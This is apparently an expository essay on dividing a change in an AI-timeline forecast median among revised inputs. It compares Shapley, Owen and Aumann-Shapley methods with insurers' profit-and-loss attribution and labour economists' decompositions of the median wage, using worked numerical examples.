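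The economist H. Peyton Young derived Shapley's rule using a condition called strong monotonicity instead of additivity. If an input's effect in one model is at least as large as in another, whichever other inputs have been revised, its share must be at least as large too. This condition makes sense for medians, so a forecaster who finds additivity arbitrary can still accept the shares. Symmetry is still necessary, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with a product of three variables that all rise from 0 to 1. Changing the variables one at a time in a fixed order meets the other conditions but gives the last variable all the credit, whereas Shapley's rule gives each a third.

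### Merging and grouping inputs

The Shapley values depend on what the forecaster counts as one input. If total growth is a single input, only two orders remain. The gap's share is −6 years in one and −15 in the other, an average of −10.5, and growth's share is +13.5. The gap's share has grown by more than half a year, although the model and the revisions are the same. Splitting growth further shrinks the gap's share, which would approach −9.2 years if the forecaster divided the fall in growth among many small, equal inputs.

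Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in machine learning, where analysts use Shapley values to divide a model's prediction among its input variables, or features. They consider a model with features A and B and add a third, C, that always has the same value as B. The predictions stay the same, but A's share changes because A now comes first in a third of the orders instead of half. They warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different figures.

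The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a remedy in 1977 for cases where some players belong together. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of a group follow one another directly, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. With c and a in one group, the forecaster excludes c, G, a and a, G, c, and averages the other four orders. This gives

G: (−6 − 6 − 15 − 15) / 4 = −10.5 years

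c: (4 + 7.5 + 8 + 15) / 4 = +8.63 years

a: (5 + 1.5 + 10 + 3) / 4 = +4.88 years.

The gap's share is the same as if growth were a single input, but the forecaster still learns how much of the 13.5 years to attribute to hardware and how much to algorithms. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, explains that groups join "all or nothing" in the outer calculation, while players in the inner one join one at a time. If every input is its own group, or all of them are in one group, the Owen value equals the Shapley share. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* points to a further extension by Winter for groups within groups, such as chip prices and spending within hardware growth.

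Under Owen's rule, the forecaster chooses the groups. A sensible grouping follows the headings readers already use to discuss the model, and it is more credible if the forecaster chooses it before seeing the shares.

### Years, logarithms and probabilities

The shares also depend on the scale on which the forecaster measures the outcome. Energy economists often convert logarithmic contributions back into ordinary units by multiplying them by the logarithmic mean of the old and new values. For waits of 12 and 15 years, this is

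(15 − 12) / (ln 15 − ln 12) = 13.44 years.

The gap's logarithmic contribution is −0.693 in every order, so its share is 13.44 × (−0.693) = −9.3 years, the same as in the earlier division in proportion to the logarithms. The two growth rates still interact, so the forecaster must average their contributions over two orders, which gives +8.1 years to compute growth and +4.2 years to algorithmic growth.

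This method has the advantage of attributing −9.3 years to the gap whether growth is treated as one input or two. It works less well where a model adds stages together, because the logarithmic effect of lengthening one stage by two years then depends on how long the other stages are. The plain Shapley share for that change would be exactly two years.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises the question of which scale to use for models that produce a probability, log-odds and a yes-or-no decision from the same inputs. A forecaster who reports a fixed-date probability beside the median has a similar choice. Take the chance that the milestone arrives within 11 years. Every input in the example has a single value, so this chance is either 0% or 100%. It is 100% in the three forecasts with the smaller gap and at least one old growth rate, and 0% in the other five. The old and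 new forecasts both give 0%, so the chance does not change, but the shares are +67 percentage points for the gap and −33 for each growth rate. The two growth rates therefore have equal shares on this scale, although compute growth had nearly twice the share of algorithmic growth when the forecaster measured the wait in years.

The gap's share stays between about −9 and −10.5 years under merging, grouping and taking logarithms, while single orders give shares from −6 to −15. Averaging over orders therefore removes most, but not all, of the forecaster's freedom to influence the share in this example.

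### Combinations that nobody believed

About half of the gap's share, −5 of the −9.92 years, comes from the fall in the wait from 30 years to 15. The 30-year wait combines the old gap with both new growth rates, a forecast that the forecaster may never have held. If the forecaster actually revised compute growth, then the gap, then algorithmic growth, the average includes five other orders of revision that never happened.

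Critics of Shapley values in machine learning have emphasized such combinations. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, note that, with census records, the calculation may pair "never married" with "husband". Kumar and colleagues describe a model trained on two variables and their product. Replacing the product with a value from another record creates a case unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output is little more than a guess. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues more broadly that every coalition is allowed in game theory, whereas an explanation should exclude some sets of features, and that including them can give misleading shares.

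Part of this criticism applies less to forecasting models. A trained model has to extrapolate to cases outside its training data, but a timeline model is a formula that its author wrote down. The 30-year forecast is what that formula implies for someone who accepts the slower growth but not the smaller gap, which is a coherent position.

Other combinations are incoherent. If a forecaster switches from time horizons at 80% success to horizons at 50% success, the current horizon and the horizon needed for the milestone both have to change. A run with one old and one new value would compare horizons defined at different success rates, so the two changes have to be treated as a single input. The Owen value doesn't solve this problem, because it still revises the members of a group one at a time.

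Sundararajan and Najmi mainly criticize the choice of v. In machine learning, analysts disagree about what it means for a feature to be absent. Some average over the values it might take, given the features that are present. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model squares y and ignores x, and the case to be explained has x = 5 and y = 5. No other case has a 5 for either feature, so knowing x identifies the case as well as knowing y does. This version of the Shapley value therefore gives x half the credit, although the model never uses it. They argue that with so many versions in use, the uniqueness result loses its meaning.

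They prefer to replace each absent feature with its value in a chosen baseline case. For a forecast with single-valued inputs, this is the same as v(S), with the old forecast as the baseline. Analysts in machine learning often have no obvious baseline, and Kumar and colleagues note that the average prediction, a common choice, may not match any possible case. A forecast revision does have an obvious baseline, because readers saw the old median and want to know why it changed.

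### What a share cannot tell a reader

A Shapley share doesn't match the change in any reader's forecast. Someone who accepts everything in the new forecast except the smaller gap would have a median of 30 years, but removing the gap's share from the new median gives 24.9. Someone who keeps the old forecast and accepts only the smaller gap would have a median of 6 years, but adding the share to the old median gives 2.1. Kumar and colleagues make this point about people who want to change a model's decision. The effect of changing one input is only one of the differences that a Shapley value averages, and they doubt that averaging over all possible comparisons is a sensible way to summarise them.

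Users tend to miss this. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a popular Shapley tool calculates but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. Readers of a timeline update could easily misread a line such as "smaller gap: −9.9 years" in a similar way.

Shapley shares can still be useful when someone needs the parts to add up to the total and has no reason to favour any order. German life insurers are in that position when they split a surplus. For most readers of a forecast, a swap-out effect is more useful.

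### Admitting only some orders

Symmetry is hard to defend if one revision caused another. Frye and colleagues drop that axiom and keep the other three. Their asymmetric Shapley values are weighted averages over orders. To reflect known causes, they give equal weight to every order in which causes come before their effects and no weight to the rest. They also describe the reverse arrangement, which favours immediate causes over root causes.

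The weights can change the shares considerably. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley share. When they placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status, education and occupation, sex had the largest share, because it helps predict several of the later features.

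Suppose again that slower compute growth also slowed algorithmic growth. Averaging over the three orders that place c before a gives −10.33 years for the gap and +6.67 years for each growth rate. Compute growth gets less credit than before, even though it is the supposed cause, because v(S) still does not let algorithmic growth respond to it. Frye and colleagues avoid this by using a version of v in which knowing a cause also changes the expected values of its effects.

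A forecaster can do something similar by letting algorithmic growth (a) respond as soon as compute growth (c) changes. If slower compute growth caused the whole fall in algorithmic growth, revising c lengthens the wait from 12 years to 30 with the old gap, and from 6 to 15 with the new one. Averaged over the three orders, compute growth then contributes +15 years, the gap −12 and algorithmic growth 0.

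Kumar and colleagues state that a redundant effect of this kind leaves the other asymmetric shares unchanged, but those shares can change when the orders are weighted equally. If the forecaster left algorithmic growth off the list, the gap and compute growth would each come first in one of the two orders, and their shares would be −10.5 and +13.5 years. With algorithmic growth on the list, compute growth comes before the gap in two of the three orders. It is therefore better to leave out an input that only follows from another.

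The forecaster doesn't need complete causal knowledge. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, has users specify a partial causal order and treat features equally where they don't know the direction. If a timeline model's code rules out some orders, the forecaster can likewise give those orders no weight and average over the rest. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. Frye and colleagues see it as a scale from the ordinary Shapley value, which assumes no causal knowledge, to a fully known causal structure, which may leave only one order. In both views, the forecaster has to publish the causal assumptions for readers to understand the shares.

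### Reporting interactions beside the shares

An average also hides how much an input's effect varies. Printing the range of credits beside each share shows that the effect depends on the other revisions, but it doesn't show which ones.

Reporting interactions separately does show that. With three inputs, a reader can reconstruct every forecast from the seven effects in the table above. Someone who accepts both growth revisions but not the smaller gap can add 8, 3 and 7 to the old wait of 12 years and get 30.

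With more inputs, a forecaster can report only the individual effects and the pairs, and divide each larger interaction equally among the pairs it contains. In the example, this splits the three-way interaction of −3.5 years among three pairs. The individual effects remain −6, +8 and +3 years, and the pairs become −5.17 for G with c, −2.67 for G with a, and +5.83 for c with a. These six figures add up to +3 years. Seven inputs would give 28 figures, too many for a headline but few enough for an appendix. The reader can no longer reconstruct every forecast exactly, but can see that the two growth revisions reinforce each other and that the smaller gap weakens both.

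## Insurers' profit reports: the three methods compared on market data

European insurers have to divide up changes of this kind. Article 123 of the Solvency II Directive, part of the EU's rules for insurance companies, requires them to review the causes and sources of their profits and losses at least once a year. An insurer that calculates its capital needs with its own internal model must show how the risks in that model, such as interest rates and exchange rates, explain those profits and losses. Article 240 of the accompanying regulation requires the attribution to be "objective and transparent" and consistent over time. Neither article prescribes a method or an order for changing the risk factors. Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2025) report in *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations* that most practitioners change the factors one at a time, in an arbitrary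 order, once a year.

Candland and Lotz (2014), in *Profit and Loss Attribution*, define the task as analysing the change between two valuations and linking it to changes in the risk factors. A forecaster explaining a revision does the same with two forecasts. The value of a portfolio at last year's market prices corresponds to v(∅), and its value at this year's prices corresponds to v(N). The insurer can find every other v(S) by valuing the portfolio at a mix of old and new prices.

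Unlike a forecaster, who often rewrites the model, an insurer usually keeps the same formula while the market moves. Market prices also follow a path that anyone can look up day by day, while a forecaster's inputs typically stay the same for months and then change all at once.

Forecasters know exactly which inputs they changed, so in one respect attribution is easier for them than for insurers. Ellenberg (2026), in *Risk Attribution under IFRS 17*, considers insurers who have to explain why they expect to pay more in claims. Accidents may have become more frequent or more severe, or prices may have risen, and in a period of economic stress these causes can look the same in the data. Ellenberg warns of "false precision" when insurers publish exact percentages despite this, and suggests describing scenarios instead.

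### Twenty years of a corporate bond

Flaig and Junike compared the methods on a US corporate bond held by a European investor, using market data from the end of 2002 to the end of 2022. The bond has an A rating and always has ten years left to run. Its value in euros, per dollar of face value, is

P = x / (1 + r + s)¹⁰,

where x is the price of a dollar in euros, r the US interest rate and s the credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand for the risk of default. The formula has much the same shape as the three-input model G / (c + a). One factor multiplies the result, and the other two are added together before dividing.

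Flaig and Junike changed one factor at a time from its value at the start of each interval. The unexplained remainder averaged 0.4 percentage points of face value, ignoring signs, with annual or quarterly intervals and 0.3 points with monthly or daily ones. It was much larger in some years, such as −2.4 points in 2020 with quarterly intervals and −0.8 points in 2003 even with daily ones.

Sequential substitution leaves no remainder, but its results differed across the six orders. In 2022, with quarterly intervals, the amount attributed to the exchange rate differed by 1.9 points between the highest and lowest orders. In 2003, with daily intervals, the amount attributed to interest rates differed by 0.9 points. With monthly intervals, the average difference over the twenty years was 0.4 points for the exchange rate, 0.3 for interest rates and 0.2 for the credit spread.

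These averages are small compared with the disagreements in the three-input example, where changing the order of the revisions changed the credit given to the gap by nine years, even though the median shifted by only three. Interactions between inputs grow with the size of the changes, and market factors seldom halve within a year as the forecaster's gap did. The bond example therefore probably understates how much the choice of method matters for a large forecast revision.

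Flaig and Junike recommend Shapley shares, calculated over monthly or shorter intervals, because they add up to the year's profit and don't depend on an arbitrary order. Market data can't be used to check whether these shares are more accurate than the others, since nobody knows the true division of a year's profit. In 2022, the choice of interval changed the average credit for the exchange rate by as much as 1.0 point. Results from daily and monthly intervals differed by less than 0.2 points in every year.

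### A hedge that hides a currency loss

Flaig and Junike's other argument for averaging is the currency-hedged investment in US shares. In 2003 the S&P 500 rose from 880 to 1,110 points, and the dollar fell from 0.95 to 0.79 euros. The investor holds one unit of the index and has agreed in advance to sell 880 dollars at 0.95 euros each. With the index at Y and the dollar at X, the portfolio is worth

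P = XY + 880 × (0.95 − X).

It was worth 836.0 euros at the start of the year and 1,017.7 at the end, a gain of 181.7. If only the dollar falls, the value stays at 836.0, and if only the shares rise, it is 1,054.5. These four values produce all the attributions, in euros:

| Method | Exchange rate | Shares | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time from the start | 0 | +218.5 | −36.8 |
| Exchange rate first, then shares | 0 | +181.7 | 0 |
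| Shares first, then exchange rate | −36.8 | +218.5 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | −18.4 | +200.1 | 0 |

The last row corrects the averages that Flaig and Junike print, +20.45 and +161.25 euros, but the correction doesn't affect their main point. A portfolio manager who sees a zero beside the exchange rate may wrongly conclude that the hedge is complete. It covers only 880 dollars of an investment now worth 1,110, and the other 230 dollars lose value whenever the dollar falls. The average shows that this risk exists, but so does the order that changes the shares first. That order's figure is also easier to use, because it is exactly 230 dollars times a fall of 0.16 euros per dollar, or 36.8 euros.

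### Splitting the change into small steps

An insurer can also replace the arbitrary order with the actual order of events by splitting the year and attributing each part separately. Suppose the shares made their whole gain by June and the dollar fell afterwards. Only one factor moves in each half-year, so the exchange rate's contribution is −36.8 euros whichever order the insurer uses. If the dollar fell first, the contribution is zero.

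Usually both factors move within every interval, so the order still matters, though often less. The interaction between two factors is roughly proportional to the product of their changes. If the factors move smoothly, halving the length of each interval makes each product a quarter as large and doubles the number of products, so the total interaction falls by half, and it approaches zero as the intervals get shorter.

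This argument fails for market prices because they are too jagged. Their ups and downs partly cancel over time, so halving an interval shrinks the typical move by only about 30%. The product of two factors' moves is then half as large, but there are twice as many products, so the total doesn't shrink. Positive and negative products cancel if the factors move independently, but if the factors tend to rise and fall together, the products add up to a lasting interaction, called covariation. This may be why Flaig and Junike still found that results differed between orders, even with daily data.

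Junike and colleagues show that, as the intervals shrink to zero, each factor's credit converges to a limit for any chosen order, provided the portfolio's value is a function of the risk factors with continuous second derivatives. If no two factors have any covariation, the limit is the same for every order. Otherwise the limit depends on the order, and they average over the orders. They prove that, within a broad class of methods, only this average adds up to the total and treats the factors symmetrically.

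The smoothness condition matters. In one of their examples, the value is the absolute difference between two factors that always move together, so it stays at zero. The factors jump at fixed times by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, up or down at random. As the intervals get finer, sequential substitution credits the first factor with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, a sum that grows without limit, and gives the second an equally large negative credit.

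Christiansen's earlier paper, *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses*, justified the small-step limit without averaging by requiring that short delays in the data not change the attribution much. Junike and colleagues, including Christiansen, later showed that this requirement fails even for the product of two random factors that move in lockstep, because the limit then depends on which factor's data arrives first.

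Averaging over every order takes a lot of computing when there are many factors. Junike and colleagues prove that in the limit one order and its reverse are enough, provided no two factors jump at the same moment. In their simulations of a currency-exposed share option, this shortcut came within 0.6% of the full average 95% of the time. For an option on a basket of shares with 30 risk factors, they estimate that monthly attributions for one year would take 390 seconds with the shortcut and over 3,300 years with the full average.

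A forecaster can't rely on the shortcut, because several inputs jump at once in a forecast revision, and the shortcut excludes that case. In the three-input example, compute growth gets +9.5 years from one pair of opposite orders and +7.75 from each of the other two pairs, while the full average is +8.33.

### Moving all the inputs together

When nobody knows the path, an analyst can assume one. The Aumann-Shapley method, named after Shapley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, moves every input from its old value to its new one along a straight line, so that all of them are a tenth of the way at the same time, then two tenths, and so on. Boehme (2013), in *Aumann-Shapley Values*, recommends it to actuaries. For an input that changes from u to v, the credit is

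(v − u) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x) dz,

where f is the model's result, ∂f/∂x its sensitivity to that input, and z the fraction of the way along the line. The integral is the average sensitivity over the journey.

In the three-input example, G falls by 6 along the line while total growth, c + a, falls from 1 to 0.4. The sensitivity of the wait to G is 1 / (c + a), so the gap's credit is

−6 × ∫₀¹ dz / (1 − 0.6z) = −9.16 years.

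Compute growth gets +8.11 years and algorithmic growth +4.05, and the three figures add up to +3. A forecaster who prefers to avoid calculus can reach them by dividing the revision into equal steps and using sequential substitution within each step:

| Number of steps | Gap's credit over the six orders, in years |
|---|---|
| 1 | −6 to −15 |
| 2 | −7.3 to −11.8 |
| 12 | −8.8 to −9.5 |
| 100 | −9.12 to −9.21 |

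The order no longer matters here because the inputs move smoothly. Boehme shows that three points on the line (the start, middle and end) can give a good approximation. Here they give −9.21 years for the gap.

The method has two advantages over Shapley shares. First, merging the two growth rates into one input leaves the gap's credit at −9.16 years, whereas its Shapley share moves from −9.92 to −10.5. Boehme found the same with a bond that lost $110,336 when its yield rose and a year passed. Splitting the yield into an interest rate and a credit spread changed the Shapley share for the passage of time from $36,616 to $36,853, but the Aumann-Shapley credit stayed at $37,284. Second, inputs that matter only through their sum get credit in proportion to their changes. Compute growth fell by twice as much as algorithmic growth, so it gets exactly twice the credit. But Friedman and Moulin show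 that under this method, unlike under Shapley's rule, an input can lose credit when its own change gets larger.

For the hedged investment, the two methods agree. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove that they always agree only for models that are sums of terms, each either a product of different inputs or a function of a single input. The value of the hedged shares has this form. On a graph with the dollar's price on one axis and the index on the other, the two orders follow opposite sides of a rectangle, and their credits for the exchange rate differ by its area, 0.16 × 230 = 36.8 euros. The straight line cuts the rectangle in half, giving −18.4 euros. The credit from any route between the same corners depends on the area the route encloses. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020)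 also uses this relationship to connect the two methods.

Evans (2014), in *More Techniques for Better Attributions*, objects that risk factors don't move in straight lines or in unison, and argues that the path they actually took gives the theoretically correct attribution. Evans tested several monthly methods against the sum of daily attributions, using ten successive six-month S&P 500 options issued from the end of 2007. The Aumann-Shapley method and the average over orders had errors of about the same size. Both did badly in June 2011, when the options' sensitivities moved far outside the range between their values at the start and end of the month. Evans concludes that shortening the intervals helps more than adding points on the straight line. The comparison assumes that the observed path is the right standard, which is reasonable for an option whose price moved every day.

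### Whether a forecast revision has a path

An update to a timeline model usually has no such path. Several inputs change on the day the forecaster publishes, so dividing the calendar more finely cannot separate their effects. When factors jump together, the limit that Junike and colleagues recommend averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be changed. The result is a set of Shapley shares, calculated separately for each update.

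Publication dates can still change those shares. Suppose the forecaster lowers compute growth and halves the gap in one update, then lowers algorithmic growth in the next. Averaging over orders within each update attributes −8 years to the gap, +6 to compute growth and +5 to algorithmic growth. A single combined update with the same first and last forecasts would have attributed −9.92, +8.33 and +4.58.

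The forecaster could adopt the straight line as a convention. Its appeal is that the wait rises steadily from 12 to 15 years and never passes through the 30-year forecast, which perhaps nobody believed. But whether a line is straight depends on how the inputs are described. Sun and Sundararajan show that changing an input's units or zero point makes no difference. Using doubling times instead of growth rates, as many timeline models do, does make a difference, because one is proportional to the inverse of the other. If the doubling times move in a straight line instead, the gap's credit goes from −9.16 to −10.56 years. Shapley shares don't change, since they use only the old and new values.

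Some revisions, such as replacing one equation with another, have no halfway point. A revised probability distribution has several, because the forecaster could average the percentiles of the old and new distributions or draw from each half the time, and the resulting medians can differ.

A median can also jump along the line, and Boehme notes that the Aumann-Shapley method fails at jumps. In the earlier example, two gaps that were fixed at 3 months became equally likely to last 1, 3 or 10. Suppose the forecaster draws each gap from its new distribution in a growing share of the runs. The median total stays at 6 months until that share reaches about 88%, then jumps to 11. Everywhere except at the jump, the median's sensitivity to either revision is zero, so the method attributes nothing to either and leaves all five months unexplained. Small sequential steps don't help, because whichever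 gap the forecaster is changing when the median jumps gets the full five months.

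## Wage studies: dividing a change in a median instead of a mean

Labour economists faced the problem of explaining a change in a median long before forecasters did. They want to know how much of a change in the median wage came from, say, better-educated workers or weaker trade unions, but their standard method for the mean wage doesn't work for the median. A wage survey lists thousands of workers with their characteristics and wages, much as a Monte Carlo forecast lists thousands of runs with their input values and arrival dates.

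### Why the usual method works for means

The method for means goes back to papers that the economists Oaxaca and Blinder published in 1973. It treats a worker's wage as a sum of characteristics, such as years of schooling, each multiplied by what employers pay for it. The change in the mean wage between two periods is then

Σ (x̄ₖ,new − x̄ₖ,old) × bₖ,old + Σ x̄ₖ,new × (bₖ,new − bₖ,old),

where x̄ₖ is the workforce's average for characteristic k and bₖ is the pay for one unit of it. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2018), in *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions*, call the sum on the left the composition effect, because it comes from changes in who is working. The sum on the right is the wage structure effect, which comes from changes in pay for the same characteristics.

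Suppose the share of graduates rises from 20% to 40% while their extra pay rises from $10 to $15 an hour. Graduates' extra pay now adds $6 to the mean wage, up from $2. The formula attributes $2 of the $4 increase to composition and $2 to wage structure. If the calculation starts from the new period instead, the figures are $3 and $1, so the order of these two steps matters even for a mean. But within the composition effect, it doesn't matter whether education or union membership changes first, because each affects only its own term in the sum.

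That property depends on the mean. A workforce's mean wage is the average of the mean wages of union members and other workers, weighted by the size of each group, but no such rule connects the medians. Rothe (2012), in *Decomposing the Composition Effect*, argues that for nearly every statistic except the mean, a complete division of the composition effect among characteristics requires arbitrary choices. Some of the effect comes from several characteristics changing together, and some from changes in how often characteristics occur together in the same person.

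### Reweighting a workforce

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, worked with the whole wage distribution instead of a formula for one statistic. To explain why American wages became more unequal between 1979 and 1988, they considered four causes: a 27% fall in the real value of the minimum wage, the decline of unions, changes in workers' other attributes, and shifts in supply and demand for different kinds of workers. They counted the rest of the change as unexplained, including any effect of new technology that favours skilled workers.

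DiNardo and colleagues' method changes how much each worker counts but leaves wages unchanged. Among men with 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of experience, 47% had union jobs in 1979 and 35% in 1988. To estimate what 1988 wages would have looked like with the 1979 union share, the method counts each of these men in the 1988 survey as 0.47/0.35 = 1.34 workers if he had a union job and 0.53/0.65 = 0.82 if he did not. The reweighted survey gives a complete counterfactual wage distribution, so its median can be calculated as well as its mean. For the full workforce, DiNardo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely each kind of worker was to have a union job in either year.

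This assumes that having more union members would not have changed union or non-union pay. For the minimum wage, they replaced the part of the 1988 distribution at or below the 1979 minimum with the corresponding part from 1979, assuming that the minimum affects neither employment nor higher wages.

A forecaster can reweight saved simulation runs in the same way. If a revision lowers the probability of one growth pattern from 58% to 46%, each run with that pattern counts as 0.46/0.58 = 0.79 runs and every other run as 0.54/0.42 = 1.29. The median of the reweighted runs is v(S), apart from sampling error, so the forecaster doesn't have to rerun the model. But reweighting can't reproduce the effect of a rewritten equation or of input values that the old simulation never drew.

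DiNardo and colleagues then used sequential substitution, returning the causes to their 1979 state one after another. They began with the minimum wage, followed by unions, other attributes, and supply and demand. For men, this gave the following results, with wages measured in logarithms:

| Measure of inequality | Increase | Minimum wage | Unions | Other attributes | Supply and demand | Unexplained |
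|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.072 | 25% | 14% | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| Median minus 10th percentile | 0.076 | 66% | −26% | 50% | 11% | −1% |
| 90th percentile minus median | 0.119 | 0% | 34% | 2% | 27% | 38% |

All of these measure spread, but two involve the median. The decline of unions narrowed the gap below the median and widened the gap above it. Unions had lifted many less-skilled men towards the middle of the wage distribution, and such men moved back down as membership fell. The minimum wage had a large effect on the lower gap and none on the upper one.

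DiNardo and colleagues repeated the calculation in reverse, starting with supply and demand and ending with the minimum wage. This order attributed more of the change to supply and demand and less to the minimum wage. If demand for low-skilled workers had held up, fewer of them would have earned so little that the minimum affected their pay. The share of the rise in the men's standard deviation attributed to unions grew from 14% to 21%. Unions and the minimum wage together explained about 38%, almost the same as in the original order, so the minimum wage's share must have fallen from about 25% to about 17%.

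DiNardo and colleagues conclude that the reversal doesn't affect their qualitative results. This is fair for the combined role of the two institutions, but the effect attributed to unions alone rose by half. The other 22 orders might give a wider range.

They could also check their results against another period, which forecasters usually can't do. Between 1973 and 1979, the real minimum wage rose and union membership rose slightly. If the results for the 1980s were sound, both increases should have reduced inequality in the 1970s. For men, the minimum wage explained 35% of the fall in the standard deviation, and unions explained 26%.

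### The formula for small revisions

A different approach avoids choosing an order by approximating the median with something that behaves like a mean. Let F(t) be the chance that the milestone arrives by date t, and let f(t) be the density, the probability per year around that date. At the old median m, F_old(m) is 50%. If a revision makes arrival by m less likely, the median has to move later until the forecast has made up the missing probability. Probability accumulates at a rate of about f(m) a year, so the median moves by about

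−[F_new(m) − F_old(m)] / f(m) years.

For example, if a forecast assigns a probability of about 10% to each year around its median, a revision that lowers the chance of arrival by m by 2 percentage points moves the median 0.2 years later. In a flatter forecast with 4% a year, the same revision moves it 0.5 years later.

Small contributions add up under this formula because the forecaster measures each revision's effect on the probability at the same date, m, and divides it by the same density. Two revisions can still interact in their effect on that probability, but in smooth models the interaction shrinks faster than the revisions do, as with an insurer's small steps. The order therefore hardly matters when the revisions are small enough.

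Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, turned this idea into a way of estimating what moves a median or any other quantile. They replace each observation y with its recentered influence function,

RIF(y) = m + (0.5 − 1{y ≤ m}) / f(m),

where 1{y ≤ m} equals 1 if y is at or below the median and 0 otherwise. The influence function measures how strongly a single observation pulls on a statistic. "Recentered" means that the formula adds the statistic itself back in. As a result, the average RIF over all the observations is exactly the median.

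An ordinary regression of these values on workers' characteristics estimates how a small change in each characteristic would move the median. The method for means can then divide the change in the median among the characteristics without taking them in any order. Firpo and colleagues (2018) first use reweighting to separate composition from wage structure, then use RIF regressions to divide each part among the characteristics. They warn that the approximation works for small changes but may not work for large ones, and say researchers should always report its error.

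### Two small revisions and a large jump

A constructed forecast shows how large that error can be. Suppose AI progress has probability p of accelerating as systems improve. If it accelerates, the milestone arrives between years 2 and 4. Otherwise it arrives between years 8 and 16. Within each range, all arrival times are equally likely. The forecaster starts with p = 0.58 and makes two revisions for unrelated reasons, each of which lowers p by 0.06.

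When p is above 0.5, the median falls in the fast branch, at 2 + 1/p years. When p is below 0.5, it falls in the slow branch, at 8 + 8 × (0.5 − p) / (1 − p) years.

| p | Median, in years | Mean, in years | Chance by year 3 | Chance by year 4 | Chance by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 3.72 | 6.78 | 29% | 58% | 68.5% |
| 0.52 | 3.92 | 7.32 | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| 0.46 | 8.59 | 7.86 | 23% | 46% | 59.5% |

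The two revisions are the same size, but the first one applied is credited with 0.20 years of the change in the median and the second with 4.67. Their Shapley shares are 2.43 years each. Each revision raises the mean by 0.54 years, which is 0.06 times the nine-year difference between the branches' averages.

The formula for small revisions predicts a total shift of only 0.36 years. With both revisions in place, the chance of arrival by the old median of 3.72 years falls from 50% to 39.7%, and the density there is 0.29 a year:

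0.103 / 0.29 = 0.36.

This calculation assumes that probability keeps accumulating at the same rate after the old median, but the forecast has no probability between years 4 and 8, so the median jumps across the gap. The changes in probability add up exactly in this example, so the error comes entirely from using the density at one point to describe a much longer stretch.

A reader who rejects just one of the two revisions has a median of 3.92 years, so each revision has a swap-out effect of 4.67 years, and together these add up to almost twice the actual shift. It is more informative to report that each revision alone moves the median by 0.20 years and both together move it by 4.87.

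Swap-out effects can also make every revision look unimportant. If a third revision lowers p to 0.40, the median becomes 9.33 years. Removing any one of the three revisions lowers the median only to 8.59 years, so each has a swap-out effect of 0.74 years, although together they have moved the median by 5.61 years. A reader would have to reject two of them to bring the median back below four years.

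### Branches in timeline models

Timeline models contain branches of this kind, such as the three growth patterns in Lifland and Jurkovic's time horizon model. Lifland considered constant and faster doublings equally likely, while Jurkovic put 50% on the constant pattern and 40% on the faster one. With Lifland's central values for the other inputs, the faster pattern takes about half as long as the constant one.

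The jump in such a model should be gentler than in the constructed forecast, because the other inputs are uncertain too. Lifland's range for the time horizon a superhuman coder needs is so wide that each branch produces both early and late dates, and the two branches' dates overlap. Even so, the median can move quickly through any period that contains little probability. Forecasters can check for this by listing the chance of arrival in each year between the old and new medians. If those chances are much lower than the density at the old median implies, the formula for small revisions will understate the shift.

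With three branches, changing one probability means changing at least one of the others. Moving ten percentage points from the faster pattern to the slower one will delay the milestone more than moving them to the constant one. "We lowered the probability of accelerating progress" therefore does not fully describe the revision.

Wage economists have a similar problem with categories. In the graduate example, education contributes +$2 an hour to the wage structure effect if non-graduates are the reference group and −$3 if graduates are, and the constant term changes by $5 to offset the difference. Firpo and colleagues describe this sensitivity as well known. For a forecast, the simplest solution is to treat the whole set of branch probabilities as one input. A forecaster who divides it further should state, for each part, where the probability came from and where it went.

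### Reporting the chance by a fixed date

In the two-branch forecast, the chance of arrival by year 4 falls by exactly 6 percentage points with each revision, whichever comes first. For any date t,

F(t) = p × F_fast(t) + (1 − p) × F_slow(t),

so equal changes in p always have equal effects on the chance. Each revision removes 3 points by year 3, 6 by year 4 and 4.5 by year 10. The median jumps only because it is the date at which this chance reaches 50%, and that date can move a long way when the curve is flat.

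A forecaster could therefore publish the change in probability at several dates alongside the change in the median. DiNardo and colleagues did something similar for wages, plotting each cause's effect across the whole distribution because a single number can't show where a cause matters. In the two-branch forecast, the probabilities would also show that the second revision was no bigger than the first, which readers couldn't tell from the medians alone.

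Fixed-date probabilities don't remove every interaction. Suppose that one revision lowers p from 0.58 to 0.46 and another stretches the fast branch from years 2–4 to years 2–6. The chance by year 4 is now p multiplied by the chance that the fast branch has delivered by then, which falls from 100% to 50%:

| | Fast branch over years 2–4 | Fast branch over years 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.58 | 58% | 29% |
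| p = 0.46 | 46% | 23% |

Lowering p reduces the probability by 12 points in one column and 6 in the other, so the forecaster again has to choose an order for the revisions or average over the possible orders. The interaction is at least bounded, because a probability can't move by more than 100 points, whereas a median can move by decades.

The size of a revision's effect also depends on the date chosen. In this example, the chance is 0% by year 1 and 100% by year 20 whatever the inputs, so neither revision has any effect at those dates. A forecaster who picks the date after seeing the results can make a revision's effect look large or small. Using the same few dates in every update would prevent this and make the updates easier to compare.

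### Revisions to spread and correlation

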